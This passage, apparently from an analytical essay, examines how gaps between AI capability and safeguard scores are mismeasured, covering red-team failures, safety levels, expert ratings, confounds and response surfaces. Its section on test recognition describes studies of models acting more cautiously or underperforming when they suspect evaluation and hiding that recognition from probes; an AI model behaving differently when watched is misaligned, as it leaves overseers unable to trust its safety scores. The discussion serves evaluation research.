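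Kaur shows that a red team's failure to break safeguards is informative only if the team would probably have broken weak ones. If a team breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, one failure should lower someone's probability that the safeguards are weak from 50% to 10%. If the team would nearly always fail against either kind, its failure should barely change that probability. The UK government reports that every system the AI Security Institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a team that finds none may not have looked hard enough.

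A single weakness in a test can distort both the capability score and the safety score. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each one it completes. The safety score they derive from it is higher when the agent completes less, whether it refused or tried and failed. If an evaluator gives the agent poor tools, the agent will look both less capable and safer.

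Running each test only once can make the gap look smaller than it is. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, one run will usually miss the capability, while five independent runs have an 83% chance of revealing it. The same figures apply to an attack that gets past a filter 30% of the time. Attackers can keep trying, so evaluators should check whether the model or the attack ever succeeds, as well as how often.

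Some errors make the gap look larger instead. A model may have seen a capability test's questions during training, which would inflate its score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that attacks built from strings of gibberish may confuse a model into giving nonsensical responses that graders wrongly count as harmful. The safeguards would then look weaker than they are.

Whether a measured gap is too large or too small therefore depends on how the evaluators tested, and this can change as they get better at testing. If a developer hires better red-teamers and gives its models better tools between assessments, the measured gap may grow even though neither capability nor safeguards have changed.

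## Safety levels and expert ratings as indirect difference scores

Evaluators who distrust difference scores may instead sort models into safety levels or ask experts whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Neither method explicitly subtracts one score from another, but both can still rely on a difference between capabilities and safeguards, and so be subject to the same errors.

### Sorting into levels

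Management researchers often compare how people rate their own work with how colleagues rate it. Some of them worried that difference scores were unreliable, so they instead sorted people into those who overrate themselves, those who underrate themselves and those who are about right. Edwards calls these groups "difference scores in disguise". To find the people who overrate themselves, a researcher has to check whether the difference between the two ratings passes some cutoff, such as half a standard deviation. The researcher then discards the size of the difference and keeps only the category.

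According to Edwards, if the differences follow a bell curve and the researcher cuts them into three equal groups, the groups explain about 26% less of the variance in an outcome than the differences would have. The study loses as much statistical power as it would from dropping about 28% of its participants. A direct calculation gives a somewhat smaller loss of variance, about 21%. With the groups scored −1, 0 and 1, the correlation between the group and the original difference is about 0.89, which squares to 0.79.

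Grouping the gap into labels adds to the loss from measurement error. In the earlier example, measurement error reduced the gap's correlation with later incidents to about 0.35, so the gap explained about 12% of the variance in incidents. Grouping it into three labels would lower that to 9% or 10%.

The label "safeguards adequate for this level" similarly records only whether a difference is negative, not its size, because requiring S ≥ sₖ is equivalent to requiring S − sₖ ≥ 0. Its advantage over the capability-safeguard gap is that the developer can write the requirement sₖ as a list of safeguards, which removes the need for a common scale for capability and safeguards. But if the listed safeguards are insufficient, every label based on the list will be wrong in the same way.

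Meta comes close to calculating a difference score in risk levels. Its framework rates risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. Meta rated its model Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and as moderate or lower with them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of AI companies. The safeguards therefore lowered the risk by at least one level. The labels alone don't show whether the safeguards moved the model from just above the boundary to just below it or left a wide margin.

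### Mistakes near a threshold

Labels are least trustworthy for models near a threshold. Suppose a capability test has a standard error of 3.2 points and the threshold is 60. A model whose true capability is 58.4 lies half a standard error below the threshold and belongs in the lower level. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it nevertheless scores above 60 is:

1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.31

| True capability | Chance of scoring above the threshold |
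|---|---|
| 2 standard errors below | 2% |
| 1 standard error below | 16% |
| Half a standard error below | 31% |
| Half a standard error above | 69% |
| 1 standard error above | 84% |

If a more precise test halved the standard error, the same model would be one standard error below the threshold, and the chance of putting it in the wrong level would fall from 31% to 16%.

A verdict of "adequate" usually depends on two comparisons, so there are two ways to get it wrong. Suppose a model's true capability is half a standard error above the threshold, which means that it needs the stricter safeguards, and its true safeguards are half a standard error weaker than the stricter standard requires. The model is underprotected. But the developer will call it adequate if its capability score comes out below the threshold, because its safeguards easily meet the lower standard. The developer will also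 call it adequate if its safeguard score comes out too high. Each mistake has a 31% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.69² ≈ 0.52

The developer would pass this underprotected model slightly more than half the time, even though each test alone gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time.

The problem remains when developers count answers instead of estimating a score. xAI's August 2025 framework contains one of the industry's few numerical cutoffs. A model must answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, according to an evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute compiled for an earlier edition of its index. A model whose true rate is 6% should fail, but it would pass about 23% of the time on a test of 200 questions and about 2% of the time on a test of 2,000.

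### Cutting a scale to decide and to measure

Developers can fairly reply that they need cutoffs because they have to either release a model or hold it back. At some point, a small difference in evidence will change that decision. Most people accept speed limits, which also make a small difference decisive.

But a good cutoff for a decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the threshold. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model underprotected is 19 times as bad as applying stricter safeguards to a harmless one. The developer should then apply the stricter safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 20. If the evaluator had no prior view of the model's capability, a score half a standard error below the threshold implies a 31% chance that the true value is above it. A score three standard errors below implies a chance of about 0.1%.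 Both models would be labelled "below the threshold", although only the first should get the stricter safeguards.

With the two errors weighted this way, the developer should apply the stricter safeguards to any model that scores above a point about 1.6 standard errors below the threshold. Google's alert thresholds provide a similar margin. The margin causes more false alarms. A model whose true capability is one standard error below the threshold would get the stricter safeguards about 74% of the time. Whether that is too often depends on how burdensome the safeguards are, which a capability test doesn't measure.

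A developer can make a yes-or-no decision and still publish the score, its standard error and the cutoff. The labels do harm when people use them as measurements, for instance to track a developer's models over time. If one level runs from 60 to 90, a model that improves from 61 to 89 stays in the same level, while one that improves from 59 to 61 moves up.

The action a label requires can also change. In the previous version of Meta's framework, a high rating meant "do not release" and a critical rating meant that development had to stop. The Future of Life Institute notes that under the current version, Meta may deploy high-risk models and continue developing critical ones, in both cases with mitigations. Someone who judged the danger of Meta's models by how many it held back might mistake this rule change for the models becoming safer.

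### Asking people to judge adequacy

The other way to avoid subtraction is to ask people to judge the difference directly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does something like this when it judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Johns suggested this approach for organisational research in the 1981 critique of difference scores, arguing that people who can describe both their actual and preferred working conditions can surely report the difference between them.

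Edwards replies that such questions only shift the subtraction from the researcher to the respondent. A scale from "much too weak" to "much too strong" prompts respondents to subtract one quantity from the other. Asking how well two things match is like asking for their absolute difference, so an answer of "badly" doesn't show which of the two is larger, and for safeguards that is the most important part of the comparison.

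Questions of this kind are also double-barrelled, meaning that they cover two things but allow only one answer. An expert may call a model's safeguards inadequate because the model seems very capable or because the safeguards seem weak. Two experts may give the same answer while disagreeing about both the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. If the developer strengthens a filter and the experts' answers don't change, the developer won't know whether they doubt the filter or now think the model is more capable.

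People may not even subtract when they are asked for a difference. Edwards reanalysed data that Rice, McFarlin and Bennett had published in 1989 on 13 dimensions of people's jobs. For each dimension, people had reported how much of it they had, how much they wanted, and how far the two differed on a scale from −2 to +2. With D for the reported discrepancy, A for the actual amount and W for the wanted amount, the regression for each dimension was:

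D = b₀ + b₁A + b₂W

If people had subtracted one amount from the other, b₁ and b₂ would be equal in size and opposite in sign, and R², the share of the variation in D that the equation explains, would be close to 1. The coefficients had the expected form for only 5 of the 13 dimensions, and R² ranged from 0.07 to 0.70, with a median of 0.28.

This is good evidence that a directly reported difference can't replace a calculated one. It is weaker evidence that people weren't comparing, because R² could be close to 1 only if all three answers were measured almost without error. In the earlier example with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.70 and a correlation of 0.60, the two measured scores account for at most 53% of the variance in true gaps. If people reported those true gaps with a reliability of 0.70, R² would be about 0.37 even if everyone subtracted correctly. The coefficients would also be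 unequal, because the regression gives more weight to the component with less error. Measurement error could therefore explain much of the median result, though it would have to be very large to produce an R² of 0.07.

The count of five is also uncertain. A dimension passed if its two coefficients had opposite signs and did not differ significantly in size, but when the data are noisy, coefficients that differ in size can still pass.

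The results from these workers may not apply to experts on AI safety. The workers described their own jobs without training or a shared standard, and experts with written criteria may be more consistent. Experts may also have good reasons to depart from the two scores. If a model's average safeguard score looks fine but almost nothing protects its weights, an expert who knows this should call the safeguards inadequate, and a regression on average scores would explain that correct judgement badly. The reanalysis includes no outcome that could show whose judgements were accurate, so it gives no reason to prefer a calculated gap to an expert's opinion. It does give evaluators a reason to have experts rate capability and safeguards separately before asking them whether the safeguards are adequate to the capability.

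### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The AI Safety Index is probably the best-known attempt to have outside experts grade AI companies on safety. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked seven reviewers to grade nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The panel included machine learning professors, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and governance specialists, such as Robert Trager.

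The reviewers worked from evidence that Future of Life Institute staff had collected up to 3 June 2026, mainly company documents, benchmark results and news reports, along with a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify the companies' claims. It also couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. The grades therefore omit most of weight security, one of the main safeguards in the companies' own frameworks.

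The index's reviewers graded companies' practices, not their models' capabilities. The staff used a public ranking of models to help choose which companies to include, but capability also affects the grades through the criteria. In the existential safety domain, companies should have "detailed, actionable strategies that match the extraordinary risks they acknowledge". To apply this criterion, each reviewer has to assess the risks and judge whether the strategy matches them. A company's grade can therefore fall because its strategy got worse, or because its models became more dangerous while the strategy stayed the same.

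The scale for risk assessment combines different things more openly, since a B requires both "robust assessments" and serious harms that are "well-controlled". If a company tests its models very well and discovers that its safeguards don't work, one reviewer might give it a B for the testing and another a D for the harms. The average would be a C, which on this scale describes a company with partial assessments and harms that are mostly under control, though neither reviewer judged the company that way.

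The index concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for governing them. Its grades can't establish this, because there is no capability score to compare them with. The conclusion may well be true, and the institute cites events from 2026 in support, including the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Reviewers gave each domain a letter grade, with no fixed weights for the evidence within it. The staff converted the letters to numbers, averaged them across reviewers and then across domains, and converted the result back to a letter. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The main table lists a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the text introducing the results gives OpenAI a C+. Axios reported the C in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

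A very small change in reviewers' opinions would have raised OpenAI's overall grade from a C to a C+. If four reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising OpenAI from a C to a C+ in one domain would increase its overall average by about 0.01, and two such changes would have been enough. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is also further from Google DeepMind's 2.01 than from a C+, although both companies received a C. The index prints the averages as well as the letters, so readers can check this, but headlines and marks of decline depend on the letters.

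Readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.02 or even 0.27 is meaningful without knowing how closely the reviewers agreed. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and its account of the methods and results gives neither a measure of agreement nor the spread of the grades. Not every reviewer graded every domain, which makes the precision of the averages harder to estimate. If one reviewer's grades had a reliability of 0.50, the average of seven reviewers' grades would have a reliability of about 0.88, and the average of three would have 0.75. The institute could publish the range of grades for each company without revealing who gave them.

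The written comments show that reviewers disagreed at least about how to interpret missing evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published little about how they treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. Under a single letter grade, one reviewer can count missing evidence against a company and another can count it slightly in its favour.

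High agreement wouldn't show that the grades were right, because all the reviewers read the same evidence sheets and an omission in one could mislead them all. Agreement across the whole list would also be easy to reach, because some companies have detailed safety frameworks and others have none. Reviewers could agree almost perfectly that Anthropic belongs above Mistral and still have no reliable view on whether it belongs above OpenAI.

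An indicator sheet from the previous year, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), kept the two sides of the comparison more separate. It gave separate percentages, with fixed weights, for key risk indicators, which signal that a danger is approaching a critical level, and key control indicators, which show whether the mitigations are working. Three companies tied at 51% for their risk indicators but scored 31%, 45% and 38% for their control indicators. These percentages measure how well a company's framework defines its indicators, not the company's capabilities or safeguards. But they do show which half of the framework needs work, and readers who prefer different weights can recalculate the total.

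## What else can explain a link between the gap and harm

Suppose an evaluator measures the gap for 100 AI systems, counts the incidents involving each, and finds a correlation of 0.22 between the two. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that large in 100 systems. It is tempting to conclude that a mismatch between capability and safeguards causes incidents, and that developers could prevent some of them by narrowing the gap. But that conclusion needs several more premises:

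- Incidents depend on both capability and safeguards, not just one of them.
- The safety tests measure safeguards, and systems behave in tests as they do in use.
- Developers did not choose the safeguards, or revise the scores, in response to the danger that the study is trying to explain.
- The systems in the study resemble the ones missing from it.
- Nothing else, such as how many people use a system or how well its developer is run, affects both the gap and the number of incidents.

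Random error and weak elicitation also distort the gap, but most of these premises could fail even if both scores were perfectly precise.

### When only one component matters

The gap contains both component measures, so it can predict harm just because one of them does. If capability C and safeguards S are equally spread out, the gap's correlation with the number of incidents H is:

r_gap,H = (r_CH − r_SH) / √(2(1 − r_CS))

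With a correlation of 0.60 between capability and safeguards, as in the earlier example, very different causes can produce the evaluator's result:

| What incidents depend on | Capability's correlation with incidents | Safeguards' correlation with incidents | Gap's correlation with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Safeguards only | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| Both, equally and oppositely | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.22 |

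If only capability affects incidents, strengthening safeguards would prevent none, but the gap still predicts incidents as well as it does when only safeguards affect them. Stronger safeguards are then correlated with more incidents, because developers put them on more capable models. To tell these cases apart, readers need the separate correlations of capability and safeguards with incidents, not just the gap's correlation.

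Even when capabilities (C) and safeguards (S) matter equally, describing their effect as a "mismatch" adds nothing, because b(C − S) is the sum of two separate effects, bC and −bS. Under this formula, each point of safeguards prevents the same number of incidents on a weak model as on a strong one.

### What happened to met expectations

Research on new employees shows how a difference score can make a doubtful theory look well supported. According to the theory of met expectations, people are satisfied with a job when it turns out as they expected. Many studies measured the difference between expectations and experiences, found that it correlated with satisfaction, and took this as support for the theory. Later studies kept the two measures separate. Edwards reports that Irving and Meyer (1994) and Hom and colleagues (1999) found that satisfaction was related to people's experiences, regardless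 of what they had expected. The difference score had predicted satisfaction because it was calculated partly from those experiences.

In *Revisiting Met Expectations as a Reason Why Realistic Job Previews Work*, Hom, Griffeth and colleagues (1999) corrected their own earlier work on realistic job previews, which tell people about a job's drawbacks as well as its attractions. They had concluded that previews given after hiring reduce turnover partly through met expectations. To avoid plain subtraction, they had predicted each person's experiences from their expectations and used the prediction error as the score. Irving and Meyer objected that this residual score had the same weaknesses as a difference score. Hom and colleagues then reanalysed the data, holding experiences fixed in one analysis and separating expectations from experiences in another, and the results went against met expectations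 as an explanation. They proposed instead that previews work through employees' coping strategies and their sense that the employer cares about them.

An evaluator might apply the same residual score to AI by measuring how far a model's safeguards fall below the usual level for its capability. This shortfall has the apparent advantage over the gap of being uncorrelated with capability, but if capability and safeguards correlate at 0.60, it still correlates at −0.80 with the safeguard score. In the case where only safeguards matter, the shortfall would correlate at 0.40 with incidents, and the evaluator could easily attribute that correlation to the comparison with capability when it comes from safeguards alone.

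### Why control variables do not repair the gap

A common response to the component problem is to add capability and safeguards to the regression as control variables, in the hope that whatever the gap still explains must come from fit. For a plain difference, the algebra rules this out:

H = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃(C − S) = b₀ + (b₁ + b₃)C + (b₂ − b₃)S

The data can determine only the two sums in brackets. If they are 2 and −1, the regression fits equally well whether b₃ is 0, 1 or 50.

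When a regression includes capability, safeguards and the gap between them, statistical software usually drops one of the three variables. If it drops safeguards, the evaluator is controlling for capability alone, and the coefficient on the gap is the one safeguards would have had in its place, with the sign reversed. A finding that the gap predicts incidents after controlling for capability then means only that safeguards predict incidents among equally capable models.

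Edwards shows that controls are also misleading when researchers use the absolute difference. Suppose a regression gives:

H = 10 + C − S + |C − S|

The positive coefficient on |C − S| doesn't show that too many safeguards are as bad as too few, because the effect of a mismatch also depends on the coefficients on C and S. Whenever safeguards exceed capability, the terms in C, S and |C − S| add up to zero, so a surplus adds no incidents. Each point of shortfall adds two. If the signs on C and S were reversed, only a surplus would add incidents, although the coefficient on |C − S| would still be 1. Researchers who treat C and S as controls usually ignore their coefficients, and so miss whether the harm comes from a shortfall or a surplus.

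Squaring the difference has a similar problem, because it assumes that incidents are fewest when capability and safeguards are equal. If the number of incidents is H = 10 + 4(C − S) + (C − S)², incidents are fewest when safeguards exceed capability by two points. Response surfaces avoid this problem by estimating the effects of capability and safeguards without first subtracting one from the other.

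### Safety tests that partly measure capability

Separating the components helps only if the safety test measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked this for dozens of models. It combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation among models as possible, which came to about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. It then correlated that score with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

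| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

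Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, and that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one.

The sign of the overlap determines how it biases the gap. A test like TruthfulQA gives capable models too much credit for safeguards, so their gaps come out too small and a real link with incidents may disappear. WMDP does the opposite. If K is the share of its questions that a model answers correctly and the evaluator uses 1 − K as the safeguard score, the gap becomes:

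C − (1 − K) = C + K − 1

Using the WMDP benchmark to measure safeguards counts capability twice and barely measures safeguards, so the gap will predict whatever capability predicts. WMDP is still useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

Desai and colleagues found that scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability scores than with one another. The correlations with capability were strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, though refusal tests were an exception to the pattern. One question in BBQ, a bias test, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it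 is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

The overlap can depend on how evaluators score a test and how many models they test. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between recognising unsafe behaviour and general knowledge when the score counted correct answers on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted correct answers on the safe records alone. The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks also weakened, from −0.44 to −0.16, when the researchers expanded the sample from 21 models to 40.

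A single score can roughly summarize a model's capabilities, but may not be able to summarize its safeguards. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one general factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors to describe 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One factor was how strictly models refused requests, and it was almost unrelated to another factor that included TruthfulQA.

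A high correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't prove that a safety test measures capability, since developers are supposed to give more capable models stronger safeguards. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that separates the two explanations. TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability, at 0.70, among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. Safeguards added in that training cannot explain the result. A more direct check would be to make a model less capable, for instance by giving it worse tools, without changing its safeguards. If its safety score changes, the test also measures capability.

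### Safeguards chosen because a model looked dangerous

Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a drug that saves lives can look deadly in hospital records. AI developers likewise add safeguards where they expect danger. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 that redirect requests involving biology, hacking or frontier model development to an older model.

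Suppose two models both score 70 on a capability test, but staff notice that model A is unusually good at hacking, which the test doesn't measure. Without safeguards, A would cause 100 incidents and B would cause 10. The developer gives A a filter that prevents 80% of its incidents and raises its safeguard score to 60. B's safeguard score stays at 20. A now has a gap of 10 and causes 20 incidents, while B has a gap of 50 and causes 10. The model with the larger gap causes fewer incidents, even though the filter is effective.

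This bias hides the link between the gap and harm, and makes safeguards look useless or even harmful. Evaluators can expose it by comparing versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic has released such a pair. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong commentary, the two are the same model, except that only Fable has classifiers. Comparing their incident counts would still be unfair if they had different users, so evaluators would need to run the same attacks on both.

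Incidents can also change the scores. In its report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. That was a sensible response to new evidence, but if an evaluator calculated gaps from such ratings, the incidents would raise the gap and make the link between gaps and incidents look stronger than it should. Using only scores recorded before the incidents avoids this.

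### Models missing from the data

Developers may withhold the models that would show most clearly whether large gaps cause harm. In spring 2026, Anthropic initially kept Claude Mythos from the public because the model could find and exploit flaws in essentially all major software. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. Anthropic's November 2026 pause on releases similarly keeps models out of the data while it lasts.

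Leaving out models with large gaps usually weakens the correlation between the gap and incidents. Suppose the correlation would be 0.50 if developers released every model, and both measures follow a bell curve. If developers withhold the fifth of models with the largest gaps, the correlation among the rest falls to about 0.40.

The bias can be worse if developers decide what to release using information that the scores leave out. A company might release a model despite a large gap because only a few trusted customers will use it. The large-gap models in the data would then cause unusually little harm, and an evaluator might conclude that large gaps are safe in general.

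Evaluators could detect this selection bias by including every model a developer has trained, with its scores and any incidents during testing or internal use. Withheld models can still cause harm, as the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations showed. If the link is much stronger with those models included, the sample of released models understated it.

### Wider use brings more incidents

A popular model has more chances to cause harm, so a model with a larger gap may have more incidents simply because people use it more. Suppose model A has a gap of 20 and had 50 incidents in 100 million conversations, while model B has a gap of 5 and had 10 incidents in 10 million conversations. A had more incidents in total, but it had five per 10 million conversations, compared with ten for B.

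Raw incident counts exaggerate the link if more capable models attract more users and have larger gaps, and may hide it if the most popular model is a cheap, weak one. Dividing incidents by use would reveal either bias, but the unit of use has to suit the harm. The number of conversations may suit bad advice, but working time would be better for AI agents, which can work for hours on one instruction. For deliberate misuse, the number of attempts matters more than the number of ordinary users. A model known for dangerous abilities may attract more attempts per user, and dividing by total use would leave this real effect of capability in the rate.

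Safeguards also affect how many incidents people discover. A developer that adds monitoring may record more incidents even if fewer happen. That would make well-protected models look more dangerous and hide a link between the gap and harm. Evaluators can check for this by comparing incidents that the developer's monitors found with those that outsiders reported.

### Models that recognise a test

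An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. If it is more cautious than in ordinary use, its safeguard score will be too high, and if it deliberately underperforms, its capability score will be too low. Both errors make the gap look smaller. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) found that models told they were under evaluation distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but also shifted slightly towards underperformance.

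How much test recognition distorts the study depends on which models do it. If recognition improves with capability, the gap will be most understated for the most capable models, and the study may miss a real link with incidents. Some evidence suggests that recognition is improving. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute study that asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%.

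In smaller open models, recognition of tests seems to depend less on size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that training to follow instructions improved recognition more than size did. Many models were also responding mainly to the format of test questions. When the researchers put ordinary requests into benchmark format and benchmark questions into the format of ordinary requests, several of the models that had been better at recognizing tests did no better than chance.

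It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unmodified requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those that described the situation as real. If the models were more cautious only when they expected to be assessed, they should have complied more when told the situation was real, unless they took that statement as a sign of a test.

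Other studies also conflict on whether mentioning a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which doing so had little effect on open reasoning models, and work by Aranguri and Bloom in which it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a link between awareness and refusal, but cautions that it is only a correlation and varies between prompts. An alarming request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal.

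Researchers can avoid that problem by changing a model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal signals associated with being tested. The model then cooperated more with human misuse, but its tendencies towards deception and power-seeking changed little. Such interventions can also disturb other behaviour. But if the result holds, test recognition inflates safeguard scores more for misuse than for deception, and an evaluator should not apply the same correction to both.

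Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning is a poor way to control for recognition. In the UK figures, Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at identifying evaluations when asked, but it mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A control based on those mentions would have adjusted the scores in the wrong direction.

Looking inside the model has not solved this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods that were not given its meaning, and none worked reliably. The case was meant to be easy because the model relied on obvious cues. It used the symbol on nearly all questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam,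 but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Recognition can therefore affect the capability and safeguard scores very differently.

Some developers leave out results that they no longer trust. Anthropic said it did not report full results from tests of blackmail and other extreme behaviour for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is better than publishing a misleading score, but a study that needs the score will lose the models that are best at recognising tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but the model also mentioned being tested significantly more often. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. To find out, evaluators could compare the model's responses to similar requests in tests and in records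 of real use.

### Developers' resources and institutions

A well-run company may have both smaller gaps and fewer incidents without one causing the other. It can afford better safeguards, and it may also choose its customers more carefully, fix ordinary software faults sooner and respond faster to problems. This would make the link between the gap and harm look stronger than it is. Such a company may also look harder for incidents and disclose more of them, which would make the link look weaker.

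Wang and colleagues adjusted safety rankings for general capability and found that which developer made a model still accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Some of this could be chance, because most developers contributed only a few models. Within individual developers, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. A pattern across the industry may therefore reflect differences between developers more than changes that occur as one developer's models improve.

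The quality of outside oversight is just as hard to separate from capability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements, ordered by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. Oversight was generally under more strain where the AI's advantage was greater. But the most capable systems were also governed by AI companies' voluntary commitments, the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot show whether capability or weak institutions caused the strain.

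Two of Rost's cases suggest that institutions matter a good deal. Algorithms that help American judges with sentencing are simple enough for any trained statistician to check, yet Rost rates accountability for them as strained, because the method is a trade secret and nobody systematically investigates errors. AI medical devices are somewhat more capable relative to their overseers, but Rost rates their accountability as strong, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before approval and can recall a device afterwards. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, and two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

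An evaluator could test for this confound by comparing models from different developers that have similar capability, safeguards and use. If incident rates still differ consistently by company, something about the companies other than the gap affects them. Comparing successive models from one company controls for whatever stays constant there, such as the legal system it operates under and perhaps its culture, but not for what changes between releases. After a serious incident, for example, a company may replace its managers, hire more security staff and strengthen its safeguards all at once.

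## Response surfaces in place of differences

Even if an evaluator could remove every confound, a regression on the gap would still assume that capability and safeguards matter equally and in opposite directions. For research on jobs, Edwards and others developed a method that tests this assumption. It uses polynomial regression to relate the outcome to the two measures separately and, if needed, to their squares and product. A response surface then plots the fitted equation in three dimensions, with the two measures on the horizontal axes and the outcome as the height.

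Box and Wilson introduced the method in 1951 so that chemists could find the best conditions for a reaction without trying every combination, according to the Change Lab's *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025), a tutorial from Stanford. In a later study, Trinh and Kang fitted a surface to see how pH and the dose of alum affected the removal of cloudiness from water. Removal peaked at 92.5%, with 44 milligrams of alum per litre and a pH of 7.6, a combination they could not have found from the difference between dose and pH.

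### The constraints inside a difference

Let X and Y be the two components and Z the outcome. For AI, X would be capability, Y safeguards and Z some measure of harm. A regression on the difference is:

Z = b₀ + b₁(X − Y) = b₀ + b₁X − b₁Y

The second form shows that Y must have the same coefficient as X with the sign reversed, whatever the data look like. In *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology* (2007), Edwards treats this as a hypothesis and tests it by giving each component its own coefficient:

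Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y

If the difference is a fair summary, b₁ + b₂ should be zero. An estimated sum more than about two standard errors from zero is evidence against using the difference. The evaluator also needs to check each coefficient's sign, since two coefficients of zero would also pass this test.

Researchers who think that a mismatch in either direction is bad often square the difference, which imposes more constraints:

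Z = b₀ + b₁(X − Y)² = b₀ + b₁X² − 2b₁XY + b₁Y²

The unconstrained version is a quadratic equation with five free coefficients besides the intercept:

Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

It reduces to the squared difference only if four things are true:

- b₁ = 0
- b₂ = 0
- b₃ = b₅
- b₄ = −2b₃

The evaluator can test the first two directly and the others by checking whether b₃ − b₅ and b₄ + 2b₃ differ from zero. To test all four at once, the evaluator compares R² for the full equation and the squared difference:

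F = ((R²_full − R²_squared) / 4) / ((1 − R²_full) / (n − 6))

Here n is the number of cases. A large F means the constraints discarded real information. Edwards reports that such constraints usually fail.

### How to read a surface

Five coefficients are hard to interpret one by one, so researchers look at the surface along particular lines. They first subtract the midpoint of the scale from both components, so that zero means the middle. The line of fit, Y = X, then runs diagonally across the floor, and the line of misfit, Y = −X, crosses it at a right angle in the middle. Substituting each line into the quadratic equation gives a curve in X alone:

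| | Slope at the midpoint | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Line of fit | a₁ = b₁ + b₂ | a₂ = b₃ + b₄ + b₅ |
| Line of misfit | a₃ = b₁ − b₂ | a₄ = b₃ − b₄ + b₅ |

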